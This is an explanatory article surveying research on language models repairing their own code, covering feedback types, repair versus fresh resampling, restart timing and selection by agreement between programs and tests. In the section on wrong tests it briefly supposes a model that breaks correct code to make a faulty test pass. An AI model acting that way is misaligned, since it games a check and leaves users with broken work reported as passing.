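| Stack trace | AssertionError in the test file, line 5: `assert second_largest([7, 4, 7]) == 4` |
| Line-by-line trace | `numbers` is `[7, 4, 7]`, `ordered` is `[4, 7, 7]`, `ordered[-2]` is 7. |
| Model's own explanation | The function counts both 7s. It should remove repeated numbers before sorting. |

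A stack trace lists the function calls that were in progress when the error occurred. When the code returns a wrong output, the trace can be less useful than the expected and actual outputs, because Python's standard trace points to the test rather than the mistake and leaves out what the function returned. A trace helps more when the code crashes. For the input `[7]`, it points to `ordered[-2]`, which doesn't exist because the list has only one item.

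A debugging tool can record a line-by-line trace while the program runs. A model can also write one by working through the code, but that trace may be wrong. Neither the model's trace nor its explanation adds new observations, though writing the explanation may help the model notice the mistake. As Liang and colleagues point out in their survey, richer feedback can also be longer, noisier and more expensive, so the amount of detail is a poor measure of its value.

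Researchers sometimes withhold details from the feedback. *Dr. Boot* (2025), which describes a way of training models to repair code, normally gives the model the expected and observed outputs. On one benchmark, where the example tests overlap with the hidden ones, the model receives only a message that its output was wrong, because fuller feedback would reveal answers that count towards the score.

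### Self-Debug

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison of these kinds of feedback. Its method, Self-Debug, shows the model worked examples of debugging, then allows up to ten rounds of debugging on a new task, though most successful repairs took three or fewer. On MBPP, the prompt included one of each task's three tests, and the other two stayed hidden for scoring.

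| Feedback on MBPP | Codex | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 61.4% | 67.6% | 72.8% | 47.2% |
| Bare notice | 68.2% | 70.8% | 78.8% | 50.6% |
| Test results | 69.4% | 72.2% | 80.6% | 52.2% |
| Results and explanation | 69.8% | 74.2% | 80.4% | 52.2% |
| Results and model-written trace | 70.8% | 72.8% | 80.2% | 53.2% |

The bare notice produced about half to three-quarters of each model's best gain. Adding the test results added only another 1.2 to 1.8 points, perhaps because the model already had the expected output in its prompt. The extra detail helped more when GPT-4 translated programs from C++ to Python, with ten visible tests per program. Its score rose from 77.3% to 80.9% with a bare notice, 88.8% with test results and 90.4% with an explanation as well. The model-written trace was less reliable, and on the same task Codex did slightly worse with it than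 with the bare notice.

Most of this required running the code. GPT-4 reached only 78.4% when it judged its own translations without running them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both tended to be overconfident about their first programs.

Later researchers mostly dropped the worked examples, since newer models can follow a plain request to fix an error. Some also split the work into separate prompts. Mathews and Nagappan, for example, had GPT-4 write advice before the revision. Repair also became useful for smaller models. Arimbur reports that studies of models from 2022 and 2023 had found that weaker ones often gained nothing or got worse, and set out to check whether this was still true.

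### Seven models with five attempts each

Arimbur tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on HumanEval and on a cleaned-up set of 257 MBPP tasks. The table gives the share of tasks solved on the first attempt, after one repair round, and after all four rounds.

| Model | HumanEval, first | One round | Four rounds | MBPP, first | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 73.2% | 76.8% | 55.6% | 66.9% | 71.6% |
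| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 89.6% | 93.3% | 67.7% | 86.4% | 90.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 84.8% | 89.6% | 65.4% | 77.4% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% | 91.5% | 93.9% | 72.0% | 85.6% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 90.2% | 92.7% | 70.8% | 81.7% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 63.8% | 86.8% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 82.9% | 90.2% | 66.5% | 85.2% | 92.2% |

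The models gained 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. Each made at least three-quarters of its total gain in the first two rounds. A model's score can't fall, because the loop stops at the first program that passes, so the size of the gains is more informative than the fact that every model improved. On HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B repaired 30% of the tasks it had failed at first, while Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired 73%.

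Arimbur also varied the repair prompt on HumanEval, allowing up to two rounds of repair. Llama 3.3 70B gained 6.7 points when given only the error message, 11.0 when the prompt asked it to explain the bug first, and 12.2 when it had to reason step by step about the error, its cause and the fix. With the same three prompts, Qwen3 32B gained 3.7, 6.1 and 7.3 points, and Llama 3.1 8B gained 9.8, 10.4 and 11.6.

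The smaller differences here could easily be noise. Llama 3.3's first-attempt score ranged from 81.1% to 84.1% across the three runs, even though the first prompt was identical. With the plain error message, the same model gained 8.0 points in two rounds of the main experiment, compared with 6.7 here. So some analysis before the fix probably helps a model of this kind, but the results can't show which sort is best. Reasoning models do much of this analysis without being instructed to.

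### Which errors models can fix

On HumanEval, Arimbur's models repaired about 77% of name errors, where the code uses a variable or function that doesn't exist, and about 66% of syntax errors. They repaired only about 45% of failed assertions, which were the most common failures. The message for a name error includes the missing name, whereas a failed assertion shows only that the program's logic is wrong somewhere.

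Better messages don't remove this difficulty. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave models the failing input, the expected output and the actual output for every wrong answer. They took the 32 LeetCode problems that four models had failed most often and gave each model up to ten attempts per problem in Python and ten in Java, with the full history in the prompt. The models were DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which reason before answering, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini, which don't. Zhang and Kothari counted an error as fixed if the next program passed more tests, even if it still failed some.

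| Failure | Fixed by reasoning models | Fixed by the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't compile | 10 of 11 | 5 of 6 |
| Crashes | 24 of 30 (80%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Wrong answer | 163 of 292 (56%) | 244 of 892 (27%) |
| Too slow | 25 of 111 (23%) | 21 of 119 (18%) |

The reasoning models fixed wrong answers about twice as often as the other two models. They also kept solving more problems in later rounds, while the other two often levelled off after one or two rounds. In one problem, o4-mini had to find the minimum cost of making all the numbers in an array equal. Its first program compared too few target values and returned a cost of 122 instead of 118. It compared more values after the failing test and added still more after another failure, and the third program passed.

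Reasoning helped much less with slow programs. The feedback for these contained only a notice that the program had exceeded the time limit and a request for a faster algorithm, with no failing input. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten programs in a row that each passed over 99% of the tests and then ran out of time. A slow program often needs a different algorithm, which small edits to the old one won't produce.

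### Requirements hidden in error messages

All of Arimbur's models gained more on MBPP than on HumanEval. Arimbur argues that MBPP's shorter problems are easier to diagnose and that lower first scores left more room to improve. Another likely cause is that the feedback revealed requirements missing from the first prompt. That prompt contained only the function's signature and description, although MBPP's descriptions are vague and its original set-up includes the tests. The feedback came from the same tests that determined the score, and Python's usual error trace includes the failing assertion, with its input and expected output.

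The `second_largest` function shows how this happens. Its description doesn't explain how to treat repeated numbers, so returning 7 for `[7, 4, 7]` is reasonable. The failed test gives the model the missing rule that repeats count once. The repair loop is then credited with fixing a bug, although it actually completed the task description.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores fit this explanation. On MBPP it started behind four of the five open models, then gained 23 points in one round. In a small trial on 50 LiveCodeBench problems, 18 of them easy, Flash solved none at first and eight after repair. Arimbur attributes the initial zero partly to the required input and output format, which a model can also learn from a failure.

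Results from two other studies suggest that half or more of Arimbur's 16 to 30 point gains on MBPP may have come from supplying requirements missing from the first prompt. When Mathews and Nagappan added the tests to GPT-4's prompt before any repair, its MBPP score rose by 12.8 points, and repair then added only 5.2. Self-Debug included one test in the prompt from the start, and its best gains on MBPP ranged from 6.0 to 9.4 points, depending on the model. The models and task sets differ, so this is only a guess. A better estimate would require running the same loop with and without tests in the first prompt, and scoring both on separate hidden tests.

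*From Failing to Passing* (2026) argues that repair methods too often assume the code is at fault, when the model may have followed a poor description. It therefore treats rewriting the description as a second way to repair a program.

### Why later rounds fix less

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tried to predict when a repair loop stops being worthwhile. They ran 18 models on HumanEval and fitted an exponential curve to the normalised contribution of each attempt:

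**E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt)**

Here E₀ is the share of tasks solved by the first attempt, t is the number of repair attempts, and λ is the speed of the decline. The effectiveness has fallen by θ percent after

**t = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ**

attempts, rounded up. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ is 0.46, so the curve has fallen by half after two attempts and by 80% after four. The curve fitted 13 models very well, but each had at most six data points. It fitted three models poorly, including GPT-4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved everything too quickly for a fit.

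Adnan and Kuhn's curve starts with the first attempt at every task, while later attempts include only the tasks the model has already failed. The curve therefore doesn't show, as they conclude, that most models lose 60 to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. Suppose a model has failed 100 tasks. In any round, it has a 60% chance of fixing each of 50 tasks and no chance of fixing the other 50. It will fix about 30 tasks in the first round, 12 in the second and 5 in the third. The number of fixes declines exponentially, although the model's chance of repairing each fixable task stays at 60%.

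Their second experiment is better evidence that long repair sessions do harm. They cleared the conversation when the curve had fallen by 50% or 80%, and the model started again from the original task, still with six attempts in total. Restarting at the 80% point improved the final score for all nine models, and at the 50% point for seven. Llama 3.1 8B gained most, rising from 72.6% to 82.3% with a restart at the 50% point. Some of the other gains amounted to a single task.

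These results support restarting, but not the formula for when to do it. The earlier restart worked better for six models and the later one for three, and the study didn't compare the formula with restarting at a fixed time. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of small code models, argues more generally that repair should have to outperform fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute.

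### Correct feedback that doesn't help

A model can receive good feedback and still repeat its mistake. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Feedback Friction*, using questions in maths, science and general knowledge rather than programming tasks. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, and wrote feedback explaining the mistake. Software masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The tested models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4, could answer each question up to ten times.

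The models improved quickly for two to four rounds, then slowed down short of the score they would have reached by using all the feedback. Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong. It classified 63% to 100% of them as failures to use clear and accurate feedback, depending on the dataset and on whether Claude used extended thinking. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two wrong options, which they could have eliminated. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed improved the scores but didn't close the gap. The researchers found no sign that overconfidence or familiarity with the topic explained the problem.

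In other cases the feedback is correct but leaves out what the model needs. *Porting Declarative UI to HarmonyOS* (2026) describes small models translating app interfaces into code for Huawei's operating system. If a model invents an attribute, the compiler reports that it doesn't exist, but not which attribute to use instead. By the fifth round, about half of the revisions were exactly the same as the previous program. Extending the loop from five rounds to ten fixed only 4 of the 174 files that still didn't compile. ChatGPT had similarly repeated its code in Piya and Sullivan's experiments, but this study attributes the remaining errors to missing knowledge, which more rounds can't supply.

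### When to stop

An agent that runs its own tests may stop too early, because passing them is weak evidence that it has solved the task. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2026) gave coding agents 200 SWE-bench tasks, with and without permission to run project code. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 65.5% with permission and 63.5% without. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.2, solved 74.0% with permission and 73.5% without. Each agent failed some tasks under both conditions. Among those where it had tested its changes, Claude Code had seen its own tests pass at least once in 81%, and Codex in all of them.

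The samples were too small to rule out a benefit of a few points from running code. Some models had also seen SWE-bench solutions in training, which would make running tests look less useful. And the agents had to choose their own tests, so the result doesn't apply directly to a programmer who supplies tests of the required behaviour. Claude Code used less than half as many tokens and took about half the time when it didn't run code.

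Two or three repair rounds are a reasonable default for a short function. In AuXSpec's Lean system, most components that failed at first passed within two rounds. But a fixed limit would cut off some reasoning models that are still making progress. In Zhang and Kothari's trial on ten of their hard problems, DeepSeek-R1 kept solving more until the eighth attempt. A better rule is to continue while the program passes more tests than before, and to save the best version in case a later revision breaks it.

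If a model returns the same program or the same error twice, sending the same message again probably won't help. If the model invents a function or attribute, the programmer can add the relevant documentation. If the program is too slow, it makes sense to start a new conversation and ask for a different algorithm. When the same assertion keeps failing, the programmer should check that the test is correct and that the description doesn't contradict it.

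## Repairing a failed program or starting afresh

A repair loop nearly always beats a single attempt, but this doesn't show that repair is worthwhile, because the loop also makes more model calls. Those calls could instead be used for resampling, in which the model answers the original prompt again without seeing its failed program, and the tests could be used to pick out a correct program, as in the loop. A fair comparison gives repair and resampling the same number of calls.

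### Five attempts, spent two ways

Suppose a model has a 0.3 chance of solving a task on each fresh attempt, independently of the others. Five fresh attempts then succeed with probability

**1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83**

Now suppose the model makes one fresh attempt and up to four repairs, each of which works with probability r. The loop fails only if the first attempt and all four repairs fail, so it succeeds with probability

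**1 − 0.7 × (1 − r)⁴**

The repair loop succeeds 71% of the time when r = 0.2 and 91% of the time when r = 0.4. Even at r = 0.2, it more than doubles the 30% success rate of a single attempt, but starting afresh after each failure would succeed more often. The two methods do equally well when r = 0.3, so a repair is worth making only if it is more likely to work than a fresh attempt.

Repairing a program can take more computation and time than starting afresh, even with the same number of attempts. A repair prompt is longer because it contains the failed program and the error, and a written diagnosis adds more text. Fresh attempts can also run at the same time, while each repair has to wait for the previous attempt to fail.

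### Why later attempts succeed less often

Real tasks are not equally hard. Suppose the model has a 0.55 chance on half of the tasks and a 0.05 chance on the other half. The average is still 0.3, but fresh attempts now go like this:

| Attempt | Tasks still unsolved | Share of those it solves |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 30% |
| Second | 70% | 21% |
| Third | 55% | 14% |
| Fourth | 47% | 10% |
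| Fifth | 43% | 7% |

Five attempts solve 60% of the tasks instead of 83% because the easy tasks are solved first, leaving the harder ones for later attempts. A repair loop likewise fixes the easy failures first.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general formula. If p is the chance of solving a task in one attempt and E is the average over all tasks, then

**pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]**

If p, the chance that one attempt solves a task, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, for example, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). The first attempt solves half of the tasks, the second a third of the rest, and the third a quarter of what remains. The chance of continued failure shrinks exponentially on a single task, but its average across tasks shrinks much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this difference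 in the results of Pythia, a family of open models, on 128 maths problems.

Resampling and repair both have diminishing returns, so that is no reason to prefer resampling. The choice depends on which method is more likely to solve the remaining tasks.

### Equal budgets in 2023

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repair with starting afresh, using GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Code Llama 13B, an open model from Meta. They tested the models on HumanEval and 300 problems from APPS, a benchmark of contest and interview questions. A model wrote one or more programs, then one or more repairs for each that failed, with an explanation of the bug before each repair. The researchers compared the results with those from the same total number of programs written afresh.

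Repair often did no better than resampling, especially on small budgets. In the best configurations on APPS, GPT-4 did 8% better in relative terms with repair than with resampling, while GPT-3.5 gained only slightly, and only when it began with many programs. On HumanEval, the largest gains were 10% for Code Llama and 3% for GPT-3.5, which had little room to improve. It was hard to predict when repair would do better, because models usually repaired programs well on the same tasks where fresh attempts also did well.

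How the budget was split between first programs and repairs mattered more than its size. When GPT-4 wrote ten first programs for an APPS problem and repaired each once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two first programs and repaired each ten times, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. A varied set of first programs is more likely to include one that is nearly right, and even ten repairs rarely fix a program that is far from right.

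Better explanations helped too. When a stronger model explained the bugs, Code Llama and GPT-3.5 did better with repair than with resampling at every budget. This comparison somewhat favors repair, because the budget was measured in programs and left out the higher price of the stronger model, which could also have written the program itself. Olausson and colleagues then asked 16 people to explain the bugs in 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong. GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6% of the time with the human explanations and 33.3% with its own. On the hardest problems the figures were 14.7% and 3.7%. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones, so poor diagnosis limited GPT-4's repairs.

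### A placebo for repair

A repair prompt differs from the original prompt in two ways: it contains the failed program, and it contains information about the failure. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the two with a design borrowed from drug trials. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, first attempted all 378 tasks in MBPP+. After a failure, the model had up to eight retries in one of four conditions:

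- **Resampling:** the original prompt and nothing else.
- **Placebo:** the original prompt, the failed program, and a notice that it was incorrect.
- **Feedback:** the original prompt, the failed program, and the failing input with its expected and observed outputs.
- **Reflection:** the same as feedback, plus an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting.

The difference between resampling and the placebo measures how much seeing its own failed program hurts a model's performance, and the difference between the placebo and feedback measures how much the test output helps.

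| Model | First attempt | Resampling | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The 1.5B and 3B models scored 6.1 and 6.9 points lower when shown the failed program, and both drops were statistically significant. At 7B, the differences between conditions could be due to chance. Showing test output instead of only a failure notice raised scores by 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points at 1.5B, 3B and 7B. None of these gains was distinguishable from zero, although a study of this size could miss a gain of a few points. Feedback raised the 1.5B model's score by 12.2 points over its first attempt, so repair would have looked successful if the experiment had not included the resampling condition.

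Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries shared more than 95% of their text with it, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. More copying went with lower scores here, although a near copy can be correct, since many bugs need only a one-character fix. Reflection reduced the number of near copies by about a third and scored highest of the three conditions that showed the failed program, except at 1.5B, where all three tied.

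Another possible explanation is that any extra code distracts a small model. Verma tested this by adding two correct solutions from other tasks to the first prompt. These solutions made no significant difference at any model size, so a longer prompt probably isn't the cause.

Resampling also used the fewest tokens. Verma's headline figure of 2.5 to 5.5 times fewer tokens is relative to reflection, which makes the model write a diagnosis each time. Compared with ordinary feedback, resampling cut output tokens by half at 1.5B but by only about 10% at 3B and 7B.

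### Why the penalty shrinks

The main experiments used compressed versions of the models, small enough to run on a home graphics card. Verma repeated them with an uncompressed 1.5B model and with two models from another family, DeepSeek-Coder. The table shows how many points the placebo scored below resampling in each case. The last column gives this gap divided by the share of tasks that the model failed at first.

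| Model | First attempt | Loss in points | Loss per 100 failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 | 17 |
| Qwen 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14 |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 7 |

The penalty for repairing a failed program instead of starting afresh is smaller for models with better first attempts, with a correlation of 0.96. According to Verma, all three Qwen models stay about equally close to their old programs, but a better model's failed program is closer to correct, so staying close to it does less harm.

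Part of the correlation is arithmetic, however, because only tasks that a model fails at first can show a difference between retry methods. The weakest model failed 80% of the tasks at first, and the strongest failed 29%. The penalty per failed task hardly varies among the four weakest configurations, then drops for the two largest models. The drop supports Verma's explanation, but six configurations, two of them versions of the same model, are too few to show where the penalty disappears.

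*Falsification, Not Exposure* describes a similar experiment on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, but reaches a different result for test output. The experiment covered 290 combinations of model and task in which the model had already failed eight times, and allowed four new attempts at each. Resampling solved 26 of them, and showing the model its failed code solved 8. Adding facts from the test run to the failed code raised the total to 26, whereas adding generic bullet points of the same shape raised it only to 11.

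The test output in that experiment helped only enough to offset the harm from the code. Task selection may explain why this differs from Verma's result, because a model that has failed eight times needs new information more. The advantage of real facts over generic bullet points reversed in a small separate sample, so it may not be reliable.

### A comparison that favours repair

Arimbur also compared the repair loop with resampling. Four models had five attempts at each HumanEval task under both methods.

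| Model | Repair | Resampling | Tokens, repair | Tokens, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

Resampling beat repair for the smallest model, and repair tied or won for the three stronger ones, but the winning margins were only four to six tasks. Capability is the obvious explanation, and it fits Verma's finding that anchoring does less harm as models improve. Two differences in the set-up could also have produced these gaps.

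Arimbur compared repair and resampling at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Repair ran at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, and resampling ran at 0.8. A temperature of 0 tends to give a better first program but makes retries more repetitive, so the difference could have favored either method. Verma used 0.8 for every retry because at temperature 0 the models returned exactly the same program each time. Arimbur acknowledges that a fair test would run repair at a higher temperature too.

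The other is access to the tests. Arimbur's error messages often revealed expected outputs from the tests that determined the score, while the fresh attempts didn't receive this information. Verma's feedback condition had the same advantage and still lost at the two smaller sizes, so test access alone isn't enough to make repair win. It may help stronger models more, though, since Liang and colleagues found that they relied more on the expected outputs in their prompts.

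*What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024) removed much of this advantage by taking feedback from each contest problem's public tests and scoring on all its tests, including private ones. With either method, each model wrote up to three programs at a temperature of 0.2 and submitted one. Compared with fresh attempts, repair lowered GPT-4o's score from 27.6% to 23.1%, but raised Llama 3.1 70B's from 27.3% to 29.5% and Llama 3.1 405B's from 32.9% to 35.4%. So capability doesn't fully explain the results either. When also prompted to reason about the problem, all three models scored 2.5 to 8.3 points higher with repair than with fresh attempts. Repair may therefore be more useful to reasoning models.

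Arimbur's token savings don't show that repair itself takes fewer tokens, because the repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, while the resampling runs produced all five programs for every task. For Llama 3.3, repair used 112,000 tokens over 236 attempts, and resampling used 231,000 over 820. If resampling had also stopped at the first success and needed about as many attempts as repair, it would have used around 66,000 tokens. In Verma's experiment, every method stopped at the first success, and resampling used the fewest tokens.

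### Choosing which program to repair

A system can keep every program it has written and decide each time whether to repair one of them or write a new one. *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a rule for this decision called REx, short for "refine, explore, exploit". Exploiting means repairing the program that passes the most tests, and exploring means trying one that has had fewer repair attempts.

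REx makes this choice by Thompson sampling. For a program that passes a share h of the tests and has already had N failed repairs, it represents the chance that the next repair will work by the probability distribution

**Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N)**

The constant C sets the weight of the test results. REx draws a random number from each program's distribution and tries to repair the program with the highest number. If the repair fails, REx adds the new program to the list and increases N for the old one.

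With C = 10, a program that passes eight of ten tests starts with an average of 9/12, or 0.75. Its average falls to 0.5 after six failed repairs and to 0.25 after 24, which is the starting average of a program that passes two tests. Writing a new program counts as repairing an empty one, whose average starts at 0.5 and falls with each failure. Because the draws are random, a program with a low average is still occasionally chosen for repair.

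Tang and colleagues compared REx with simpler ways of dividing the budget, such as always repairing the best program or repairing a fixed number of programs in turn. With GPT-4, REx needed about half as many calls on the hardest APPS problems and a fifth to a half as many on a software verification task. It solved only modestly more problems in the end, and it didn't reduce the number of calls on the easiest APPS problems.

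One weakness of the rule is that a program can pass many tests without being nearly right. REx would at first favour a program like the slow ones that DeepSeek-R1 kept writing for Zhang and Kothari, which passed nearly all the tests but needed a different algorithm. CodeTriage, the system in *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026), tries to do better by learning to judge from the content of a proposed edit whether it is worth pursuing.

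*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a search tree. At each program in the tree, the system chooses whether to generate a new branch or go further down an existing one. With GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, it outperformed repeated sampling on the same budget in programming contests and machine-learning tasks.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* treats the ordinary repair loop as Thompson sampling and argues that models learn to behave this way because their training data contains many failed attempts followed by a fix. A true Thompson sampler would assign zero probability to a program already known to have failed. The frequent near copies in Verma's experiment suggest that small models, at least, approximate Thompson sampling poorly, so an outside rule like REx could still help.

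### Newer models and longer tasks

In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) measured how best to divide a given number of model calls between continuing an attempt and starting a new one. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had to write programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness, and they received the proof checker's error messages after each failure. The best results came from giving each attempt between 6 and 16 turns before starting another. In a separate test with GPT-5, starting a second attempt became more effective than continuing the first after 22 calls.

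That is far more repair than Olausson and colleagues found worthwhile with GPT-4, but the tasks also differ. A long proof has many separate parts, and the checker identifies which ones still fail, so a revision can keep most of the proof. A short function based on the wrong idea has little code worth keeping.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, came closer to repeating Verma's comparison on a recent model. An agent running GPT-5.4 mini tried to fix 75 real bugs in Python projects and failed in 181 attempts. The researchers then restored the original code and had the agent retry each failure under five conditions. Every retry, including the plain one, began with the bug report and the output of the failing tests. The last column excludes fixes that broke another test that the human fix passed.

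| Added to the prompt | Fixed the bug | Fixed it and broke nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% | 28.2% |
| Transcript of the failed attempt | 39.2% | 33.1% |
| Lesson written by the model | 37.2% | 35.6% |
| Digest of the test results | 35.4% | 30.4% |
| Lesson and digest | 39.8% | 30.9% |

Information about the failure seems to have helped, the opposite of Verma's result for small models, but none of the differences from a plain retry was statistically significant. The estimates were also unstable, since retrying with the transcript beat a plain retry by 18.6 points on the first 46 tasks but trailed it by 5.9 points on the other 29. With the larger GPT-5.4, the transcript improved on a plain retry by 10.6 points, with a margin of error of about 19 points.

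The transcript may have helped mainly by keeping the agent from giving up. The agent changed no source file in 31% of plain retries, compared with 14% of retries with the transcript. Among the retries that edited the right file, the success rates were nearly the same, at 44% and 46%. A notice that the previous attempt had failed made no significant difference by itself, so the details of the transcript probably mattered. But retries with the transcript or the digest also had more fixes that broke other tests, perhaps because both led the agent to write code aimed at the visible failures.

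### Keeping the information without the code

All of Verma's feedback came with the failed program, so the experiment doesn't show how much test output helps without that program. Adding the failing test to the original prompt in a new conversation would give the model the missing requirement without a faulty program to copy.

*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), a study of small models that write programs to control robots, gives this idea some support. With up to five retries, guidance compiled from a failure beat plain resampling by 18.1 points. Far fewer retries succeeded when the researchers combined the guidance with a request to edit the old program, though the researchers also changed the wording of the request. Feedback from a different failed run of the same task worked almost as well as the compiled guidance, so the models may have needed more information about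 the task rather than about their own mistake.

Restarting a larger coding agent can discard hours of useful work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) reports that written summaries of a failed run led the restarted agent to repeat the same faulty reasoning. Its system therefore starts a new conversation but keeps the old edits as files, which the agent can use or ignore. This worked better than restarting with nothing from the failed run.

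The timing of a restart also matters. Adnan and Kuhn's restarts improved most of their models' scores on short functions, but *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) found that a fixed early restart can lower the success rate on longer tasks. Restarting failed runs at a point calculated from measured chances of success would have raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, assuming the system leaves alone every run that is going to succeed. Restarting every run at its tenth step would have lowered the rate by 7 points, because it also discards runs that would have succeeded. Using GPT-6 Astra to decide when to restart lowered it by the same amount. Restarting is less risky on a short function, because a failed test proves that the current program is wrong, and a restart loses at most a nearly correct draft.

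## When the tests are wrong or the model writes them

Test inputs are easy to invent, but each one needs a correct expected output. Software testers call the difficulty of determining that output the oracle problem. A repair loop treats its tests as correct, so a wrong expected output can make it accept a faulty program or break a correct one. Models often make this mistake when they write their own tests, and people make it too.

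Suppose a company wants a function that counts the days of leave between two dates in the same month. Someone who is away from the 3rd to the 7th has used five days, because the first and last days both count. A model that overlooks this might write:

```python
def leave_days(start, end):
    return end - start

assert leave_days(3, 7) == 4
```

The test passes because the same misreading produced both the code and the expected output. More repair rounds can't help because no test fails. If the model instead writes the correct code, `end - start + 1`, but still expects 4 in the test, the correct program fails. The model may respond to this false alarm by removing the `+ 1` to make the test pass.

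### Choosing programs by agreement

One early way to cope with unreliable tests was to generate many programs and many tests, then look for agreement between them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had a model write 100 programs and up to 500 tests for each HumanEval task. Their method then picks a program in four steps:

1. Run every program on every test.
2. Group the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
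3. Score each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass.
4. Return any program from the group with the highest score.

In the paper's example, the task is to square a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. A third program passes four tests, but no other program behaves like it, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT therefore chooses one of the first two. The method assumes that wrong programs usually fail in different ways, so they are unlikely to form a large group.

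With the strongest version of Codex, CodeT raised pass@1 from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval and from 58.1% to 67.7% on MBPP. A simpler method, which ran the programs on the same inputs and chose from the largest group with identical outputs, reached 55.1% on HumanEval without using expected outputs. So about 8 of the 19 points CodeT gained there came from agreement among the programs, and the other 11 came from the model's predictions of the expected outputs. On the hardest APPS problems, CodeT gained only 0.4 points.

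CodeT can choose a wrong program when many programs share a mistake. One HumanEval task is to sort a list in ascending or descending order, depending on whether the "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd or even. This means the first number plus the last, but some programs added up the whole list. Four programs with this misreading passed the same 138 tests, for a score of 552 (4 × 138). Three correct programs passed 158 tests but scored only 474 (3 × 158), so CodeT chose a wrong one.

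With the weakest Codex model, CodeT ranked a wrong group first on 53 of the 164 tasks even though the model had written a correct program. Chen and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of these cases to the model misunderstanding the description. Generating more programs wouldn't solve this, because when the model's most common reading is wrong, a larger sample only makes the wrong group more likely to rank first. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) still uses CodeT as a baseline. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement to discard bad tests, so it is open to the same shared mistakes.

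### Repairing code with the model's own tests

A wrong test can't damage a correct program in CodeT, which only chooses among finished programs, but it can in a repair loop, where the model changes programs that fail tests. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured this damage with four models from 2024. Each model wrote a program and ten tests for every task, and had up to two rounds to repair the program if any test failed.

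On HumanEval, 97.6% of GPT-4o's test inputs were valid and 89.8% of its expected outputs were correct, but only 59% of its test suites had no wrong outputs. If the errors had been spread randomly, that share would have been about 0.898¹⁰, or 34%, so the errors must have clustered on certain tasks, probably ones that GPT-4o had misunderstood. For the other three models, between 45% and 57% of test suites were fully correct.

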